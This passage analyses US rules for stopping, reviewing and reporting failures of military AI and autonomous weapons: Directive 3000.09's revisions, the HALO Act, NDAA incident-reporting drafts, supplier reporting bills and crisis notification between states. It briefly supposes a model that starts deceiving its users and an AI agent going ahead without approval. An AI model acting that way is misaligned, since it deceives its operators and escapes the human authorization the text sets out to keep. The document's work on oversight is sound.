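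The two defensive exceptions cover only weapons that target equipment, but Scharre counts aircraft as equipment. A Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempting such defences is still understandable because troops need them urgently. Even exempt weapons must meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

A 2023 change to where these exceptions apply matters more for stopping a weapon. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons only if they were on board crewed vehicles or defended crewed bases. Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut a weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. An exempt weapon can now be at another location on a network or on an uncrewed boat. Its supervisor then needs a radio link to stop it, and the link may fail at the same time as the weapon. Even people close to a machine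 need a way to stop it, which the captain of the towboat that capsized in 2025 did not have.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can. The 2012 waiver clause excluded the legal review of a weapon, and the 2023 clause omits that exclusion. This probably changes less than it seems, because another part of the 2023 directive requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver doesn't affect the rule about ending an engagement or asking the operator, which is also in a different part of the text.

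There is no public evidence that the review has ever blocked or improved a weapon, so nobody outside the government can tell how well it works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or, as Breaking Defense noted, the department had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official told them he couldn't comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch.

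### Systems that the directive leaves out

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems. As a result, whether it covers a model for recognizing trucks can depend on which drone runs the model. The directive covers the model on an armed drone, because finding and ranking targets are among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If an unarmed drone runs the same model and sends its reports to an artillery battery, the directive doesn't apply to the drone, even though a false report could lead the battery to kill the same people.

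Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that disconnects parts of a military network to stop an intruder. Separate cybersecurity rules apply to such an agent, but the directive doesn't define when it must stop and ask for approval.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of this gap by bringing targeting software such as Maven under the directive. The case for doing so is strong, since the Minab strike shows that a fatal error can occur long before anyone launches a weapon.

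The main difficulty is deciding where the chain begins. Weather forecasts, fuel records and maps all influence attacks, and three senior officials can't review every program that handles them. A rule about ending an engagement also makes little sense for software that prepares a target list the night before an attack. A narrower, more practical version would apply the requirements for status feedback, traceable data and retesting to any software that suggests or ranks targets, and keep the senior review for weapons.

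### How many errors should stop a weapon?

The directive accepts that weapons will sometimes err, because it seeks to minimize failures without ruling out all engagements. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right choice for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

Anyone who rejects such a ban still has to decide how many errors should take a weapon out of service, and the directive gives no number. A commander could work one out beforehand. Suppose the department accepts one unintended engagement in 1,000. If the weapon really is that good, the chances of seeing errors in its first 100 engagements are:

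At least one: 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

At least two: 1 − 0.999^100 − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99 ≈ 0.5%

One error could be bad luck, though it would justify an immediate investigation. A second error would be strong evidence that the weapon is worse than the department believed, and a good reason to suspend it. If the weapon might hit a crowded building, a commander could reasonably suspend it after the first error. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each error, which is doubtful when a weapon strikes far from friendly troops.

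### Lost communications, then and now

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version does not include this rule.

The 2012 and 2023 texts differ less in practice than they appear to. The 2012 text still let senior officials approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs senior approval too.

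The 2012 directive required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons so that they would not start choosing targets if their link failed. The 2023 version dropped that instruction and relies on the general duties to test weapons and minimize failures. Its exception for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is "intended" to function, and a drone that starts choosing targets because of a fault is not functioning as intended. The Navy's runaway Fire Scout showed in 2010 that lost-link software can fail.

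The department does not appear to have explained the omission publicly. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department updated the policy because of advances in technology, changes in its own structure and a changed security environment, but kept the core the same. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. That is a reason to want weapons that still work when jammed, and it may be why the department removed the clause, but this is a guess.

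In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which includes a stricter version of the old rule.

| Text | Weapons covered | What the weapon may not attack after losing its link |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Individual targets or specific groups that no operator had selected |
| 2023 directive | No specific rule | No specific rule |
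| HALO Act | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Individual targets, specific groups, general classes or types that no operator had selected |

All three would let a jammed drone finish attacking a tank its operator had already chosen. They differ on a drone that is still searching for a target. The HALO Act would bar it from attacking a tank it found by itself, even if senior officials had approved the weapon.

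That is only the stricter reading. Because the bill mentions "general classes", it could also let an operator select "tanks" in advance and have the jammed drone attack any tank it finds. But nobody would have selected those individual tanks. The two readings would allow very different weapons, so Congress would need to settle the question before passing the bill.

The HALO Act is also stricter about ending an engagement. The directive lets a weapon that can't stay within its limits continue once it gets more input from its operator. The bill would halt the engagement until the operator and commander had assessed what went wrong and what to change. This would catch more faults, but in a fast battle it could put a working weapon out of action for the rest of the day.

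The bill exempts some defences against incoming missiles and shells when there is no time to authorize each shot, provided that nobody is likely to die or be seriously injured as a result. The same sentence exempts "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the words could cover the drones themselves, which would remove much of the lost-link rule in such cases.

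Unlike the directive, the bill would force the department to stop using some weapons. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the Secretary of Defense would then have another 180 days to review every covered system in service and stop all use of any he couldn't certify. The bill has no waiver for urgent need, but it would require the Secretary to justify any "continued use" of a non-compliant system during repairs, which contradicts the order to stop. How this contradiction is resolved could determine whether troops behind an air defence unit in a war zone have any protection.

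### What counts as an unintended engagement

The directive exists largely to prevent unintended engagements, so how it defines them affects what designers test for. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 text changed this to force "against" such people or objects.

Human Rights Watch objects that the new wording seems to leave out indirect harm. If a weapon hits its intended target but also destroys a power line that a hospital needs, it has not used force against the hospital. A Defense Department official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition to include anything a weapon targets by mistake.

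The official's explanation is not very convincing, because the old wording already covered a mistaken attack that caused damage. At most, the new version adds attacks that miss or do no harm. But Human Rights Watch's criticism also goes too far, because both definitions include unacceptable levels of collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Excessive damage to a power line would still count in many cases. The new wording mainly leaves out smaller harm that is lawful but unwanted, which a careful designer would also want to know about.

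The department also removed several references to "control". The 2012 text called for weapons robust enough to avoid "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official said the department had dropped the word for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the decision and the physical ability to carry it out.

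Little has changed for hijacked drones, since the 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Human Rights Watch has the better argument about drones that have lost contact with their operators without being hijacked, because an operator may judge correctly that such a drone should be stopped but have no way to stop it.

Human Rights Watch and Scharre both noted that the testing requirement was also weakened. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The newer phrase is more accurate, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never fail. The directive would be more useful if it said how much confidence is sufficient.

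### Where the US rules stand

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have finished one without announcing it.

People who want the directive changed disagree on how much. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating its definitions rather than replacing them. A yearly review would let the department respond to new kinds of failure much sooner than it did between 2012 and 2023. It would also let each new leadership loosen the rules more often, which is one argument for putting the most important rules into law.

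Congress has begun to do that, but not through the HALO Act. Two days after Schiff introduced that bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee, to which it was referred, finished its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft mostly follows a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

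The committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would require weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of how they selected targets. These requirements come closer to describing a response to failure than the directive's "clear procedures" do. But nobody can take manual control of a drone that has lost its link. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

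The committee's provisions are not yet law. The House and Senate versions of the defence bill still differed in December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### British, NATO and international rules

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of governability, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 makes a similar commitment. Both closely resemble the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable". Like the directive, they describe an ability that systems should provide and leave each country to decide when to use it.

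The Political Declaration is explicitly not legally binding, and NATO depends on its members to apply its principles. Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, is closer in status to Directive 3000.09. Ministry staff have to follow JSP 936, but it is not an act of Parliament.

A treaty could bind states in a way these documents do not. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favour of one by 2023, and wants it to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Such a treaty would go further than the HALO Act, because it would forbid some weapons even while their links were working. The United States has opposed negotiating new international law on these weapons and prefers voluntary commitments.

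## Reporting and investigating military AI incidents

Switching off one faulty weapon doesn't protect other units that run the same software, so somebody also has to report the failure, find its cause and warn them. In May 2026, the US government had no programme that did this comprehensively for AI, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), an article by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein.

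Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the annual defence bill by the committee's cyber subcommittee, would set up a central Department of Defense programme to report, track, analyse and repair AI failures. The full committee approved the bill with the programme in it, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports.

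The bill was not yet law on 8 December. Smith (2026) explains in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House committee released a final text that day, but that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation. The details below come from the subcommittee's May draft, and the final text may have changed or dropped the programme.

### What the draft counts as an incident

Under section 1501, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

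- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It makes a mission go materially worse, or becomes materially less reliable, in real use or a realistic test.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm, even if it caused none.

The fourth covers near misses, which can reveal a fault before anyone dies. It would include warnings such as the Israeli recordings of the Patriot's clock drift in 1991. The draft also covers vulnerabilities, such as a backdoor that testers find before an enemy uses it.

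The table applies these definitions to some earlier cases.

| Event | Would the draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| A drone boat capsizes its towboat | Yes, if its autonomy software counts as AI |
| Drone boats reject their inputs and idle | Probably, because the exercise suffered even though the failsafe worked |
| Hackers enter Cloud One but affect no AI system | Probably not as an incident, but perhaps as a vulnerability |
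| Staff attack a school because of an old target record | Unclear, because any AI involved may have worked as designed |

The last row shows a serious gap. If targeting software correctly passes on a wrong record, the department could argue that people caused the harm, so nobody has to report an AI incident. A better rule would require a report whenever an AI-enabled system played any part in unintended harm, and let investigators decide what caused it.

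Wiley Rein, by contrast, worries that the definitions are too broad and leave "harm" undefined. The complaint is fair because companies need to know what to report. Examples would help them more than a narrower definition, since nobody can predict every way a new model might fail.

### Deadlines, repairs and protection

The draft requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't specify a deadline or who must report. A designated official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within one programme or only locally.

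There is no specific duty to repair local problems. For the other two groups of problems, the official coordinates whatever response the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate, such as retesting the system or restricting its use. A department-wide problem also requires a written corrective action plan, and someone must confirm that the plan's measures are in place "before continued operational use".

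This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require anyone to withdraw a weapon during retesting. But the draft has no exception for emergencies. If the fault is in an air defence system that troops need that night, officials will be tempted to label it a programme-level problem, which carries no automatic halt. Letting a named commander approve continued use for a few days would be more honest. The draft also has a loophole. It requires confirmation of the plan's measures "if any", so a plan with no measures would leave nothing to confirm.

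Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The department could not punish them based on "that report alone". Wiley Rein warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. If an operator reported that she had accidentally sent a command to a drone boat, the department couldn't punish her for the report, but it might still punish her for the command, using the boat's own log as evidence.

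The Secretary would also have to report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the repairs. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

### What the 2026 defence act already requires

The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, already deals with AI security. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on protecting its AI systems from threats such as tampering and hostile prompts. Section 1513 calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards that the department can write into its contracts with companies that supply AI.

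Both sections mainly concern attackers, so even if the department has carried them out in full, a model failure caused by snow may not require a security report. Other units still need to hear about such failures.

The House draft for 2027 also has sections numbered 1512 and 1513, but they deal with other subjects. Section 1512 would speed up the adoption of new models. Section 1513 would have the department update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The updated rules would apply to software like Maven and would have to cover auditability, which investigators need.

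### Notice from suppliers

A supplier may learn of a problem before the military does, for example when a thief copies a model from the company's computers. US defence contractors already have to report many cyber intrusions, but a model can also start deceiving its users without anyone breaking in.

Two Senate bills would require companies to report both kinds of problem. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 2 June. In October, she and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

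| | S. 4656 (June) | Banks–Gillibrand bill (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Suppliers of "frontier" models, with no minimum contract value | Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, with some other conditions |
| Report within 72 hours | Stolen model weights, foreign attempts to gain access, supply chain compromises, poisoned data and altered models | National security incidents, such as stolen weights |
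| Report within 7 days | Serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model | Material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour |
| Later duties | Updates when material information emerges | Certification at least every 90 days that earlier information is still accurate and complete |

Under the October bill, as Vincent describes it, the seven-day deadline runs from when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company could put off the deadline by taking a long time to reach that conclusion. The seven-day deadline in S. 4656 is harder to evade because it runs from when the company discovers behaviour that the department's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

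The U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 also has gaps. The Secretary decides which models count as "frontier", so the maker of a small program that recognizes trucks might not have to report a fault, even though the program could contribute to a fatal mistake. Companies would report to the contracting officer, the department's AI office, Cyber Command and several others, and Congress would receive notice within seven days. The Secretary may add recipients, but the bill doesn't list the units that use the model, so a battery commander might not be notified.

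Another part of S. 4656 would help the department prepare for incidents. Before a senior official could approve AI for high-risk uses, such as supporting lethal targeting, the department would have to arrange logs and backup procedures "as appropriate". It would also need clear procedures for switching the system off, including when operators must do so. Directive 3000.09 requires such procedures for weapons but does not mention when operators must use them.

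### Separating safety from blame

Military aviation investigators have long had to persuade people to talk about their own mistakes. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise to punish anyone. A separate accident board collects its own testimony and writes a public report that can support disciplinary action. Both boards can use factual evidence such as flight recorder data.

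The House draft adopts part of this approach by emphasizing "non-punitive reporting". It doesn't provide for two investigations or explicitly bar commanders from using a witness's statement against that witness. Without an explicit bar, a lawyer would probably advise an operator to say as little as possible.

The main argument against confidentiality is that some failures deserve blame. If senior commanders bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources said, the families of the dead have a strong claim to a public account. By running two investigations, a military can give them that account without making every operator afraid to speak. This takes more people and means questioning some witnesses twice, so it is best reserved for deaths and other serious harm. A near miss usually needs only the safety investigation.

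Incidents involving AI are harder to investigate because the supplier may have both the best evidence and a reason to blame the user. After a drone boat capsized the boat towing it in 2025, for example, L3Harris pointed out that the operator was not its employee. Investigators should therefore have their own copy of the logs instead of relying on a summary from either side.

### Evidence to preserve

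An AI incident report needs evidence that an ordinary accident report might leave out. Crash wreckage usually stays in place until investigators arrive, but a software update can erase a faulty model in seconds, often because someone is trying to fix it.

| Evidence | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings and any standing instructions | Whether an update caused the failure |
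| The original inputs, with their sources and dates | Whether a picture was false or a record was old |
| The model's outputs, including its confidence | Whether the model erred or another program changed its answer |
| What the screen showed and what the operator did, with times | Whether the operator had a reason and enough time to object |
| A list of other units with the same version | Who needs a warning |

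If a drone's model misses a truck, investigators can run the saved picture through the saved model. If the model misses the truck again, they can look for a weakness in the model or a pattern on the truck. If it finds the truck, the picture or the model may have been different during the flight, perhaps because of an intruder or an unrecorded update. This test works less well for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators need a record of the original answer as well as the saved model and input.

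Saving everything for a while is fairly cheap on the ground. Video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour. For 100 drones that each fly 10 hours a day:

100 × 10 × 2.25 = 2,250 gigabytes a day

2,250 × 30 ≈ 67,500 gigabytes a month

The data would fit on a few large hard disks. Sending it all by radio during a battle would be much harder, so drones should store it on board until they land. If a drone crashes in enemy territory, the evidence may be lost, and the stored data could help the enemy. Encryption reduces that second risk, and the drone can send a short record of its model's version and outputs during the flight.

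Records of who approved an action are often weak too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version the committee reported in June, listed a pilot programme for technology to prove which person authorized a consequential action. The research title of December's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not list it, though negotiators may have moved it elsewhere in the bill. The programme would be worth keeping because, after an unlawful strike, investigators need to know whether an officer approved the target, a colleague used the officer's login, or an AI agent went ahead without approval.

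### How much reporting is enough?

A central programme can detect a fault that no single unit would recognize. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears at random once in 2,000 operating hours, and each unit runs the model for 200 hours a month. Analysts need two similar reports before they suspect a pattern. If they receive an average of m reports a month, the chance of at least two is:

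P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

| Who reports | Average reports a month (m) | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, every time | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 50 units, one event in ten | 0.5 | 9% |
| 50 units, half of all events | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50 units, every time | 5 | 96% |

The second row is the best argument for protecting people who report incidents. Fifty units together have plenty of evidence, but if fear of punishment prevents nine in ten reports, analysts will probably miss the pattern that month.

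Too many reports can also hide a pattern. A detector that examines 10,000 objects a day and mislabels 1 per cent makes 100 errors a day. If each error took 20 minutes to report, the unit would need more than 33 hours of staff time every day. Software should log these ordinary errors automatically, and people should write reports about harm, near misses and sudden changes, such as an error rate that doubles after an update.

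Wiley Rein also suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the department if broad reporting rules apply to them. The draft does cover development and testing, where faults are normal. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt ordinary bugs in a prototype unless the same code is already in service or the fault endangers someone during a test. Exempting all prototypes would be a mistake, because soldiers used the NGC2 command system in live artillery exercises while it was still a prototype.

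### Secrecy and allies

A database of every known weakness in US military AI would be extremely valuable to an enemy, which is a good reason to restrict access to it. Units that use the faulty software should still be warned, and a warning can often leave out how the fault works. In 1991, for example, the Army could have told Patriot crews to restart the system every eight hours without explaining the clock error. An enemy who intercepted that warning would have learned that something was wrong, but not necessarily how to exploit it.

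Some warnings reveal the weakness in an AI system. If a model can't reliably find trucks with a certain pattern on the roof, a warning telling operators not to rely on it for those trucks has to describe the pattern. Commanders could send the warning only to units facing an enemy who might use the pattern, but other units may encounter it too. If the enemy is already using the pattern, keeping it secret offers little protection.

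Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. The House draft's requirement for an unclassified annual report would help a little, because Congress and the public could at least see whether the number of reported incidents was rising. But a rise might mean either that the systems had become worse or that people had become more willing to report incidents.

Section 1501 doesn't mention allies, though they may run the same software, as Israel did with the Patriot, or fly through airspace that it helps to defend, as the British Tornado did. Governments have reasons to be cautious about sharing information, because an ally may leak a secret and a supplier may object to sharing details of its product. But an ally usually needs to know only which version is affected, the conditions in which it fails and the temporary restriction on its use. Because clearing a secret document for release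 can take longer than a battle, armed forces should agree on contacts and a format for sharing this information before they operate together.

If the failure kills an ally's personnel, that ally will also want evidence for its own inquiry. British and American investigators judged the Patriot crew differently after the loss of the Tornado. Giving both countries the same logs would not guarantee agreement, but it would limit any dispute to how to interpret them.

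### Telling another state about a mistake

If an American drone mistakenly attacked a Chinese patrol boat in peacetime, Chinese commanders might think a war had begun. They would have to decide what to do before any investigation could finish.

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan but killed nobody. India publicly admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two armies had a hotline. An Indian inquiry later blamed officers for departing from procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. A military should therefore send its first message about an accident quickly, without guessing at the cause.

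A useful first message could fit into a short telephone call:

1. The attack was unintended, and this is when and where it happened.
2. These other weapons are still moving, and this is where they are heading.
3. We have stopped these operations.
4. This officer will stay on the line and call again within the hour.

The second item is the hardest for a military to accept, because giving away a runaway drone's position lets the other side shoot it down and perhaps recover secrets from the wreckage. But if nobody can recall the drone and it is about to attack again, losing it is much better than letting it kill more people. The message doesn't need to describe the model or its weaknesses.

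The other state may not believe the message, because a government could blame AI for an attack it had ordered. Visible actions, such as pulling back similar drones, are more convincing than an apology. The sender could also hand over a hash of the drone's log on the first day, so that the other state could check a log released later for any changes made since then. The sender would have to hash each part of the log separately to release some parts and keep others secret.

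The United States already has military telephone links with Russia and China. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A year later they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states adopt a similar agreement for incidents with autonomous systems. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than a ban on autonomous weapons, because each side benefits from hearing about the other's accidents.

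A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement on AI incidents should therefore name several contacts, including officers below the level of minister, and the two sides should test the line regularly. The Senate committee's defence bill includes a section on a crisis management strategy for the South China Sea, according to the contents published by the legislative website Bill Sponsor. That strategy would be a sensible place to plan for a drone attacking the wrong boat.

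Countries already at war have much less reason to admit a mistake, since the enemy could use the information to attack. They can still warn about a weapon drifting towards a hospital or a neutral ship, and can pass the warning through a third country if they have no direct line. If a neutral state's ship is hit, the attacker should tell that state directly and give the ship's position first so that rescuers can reach the crew.
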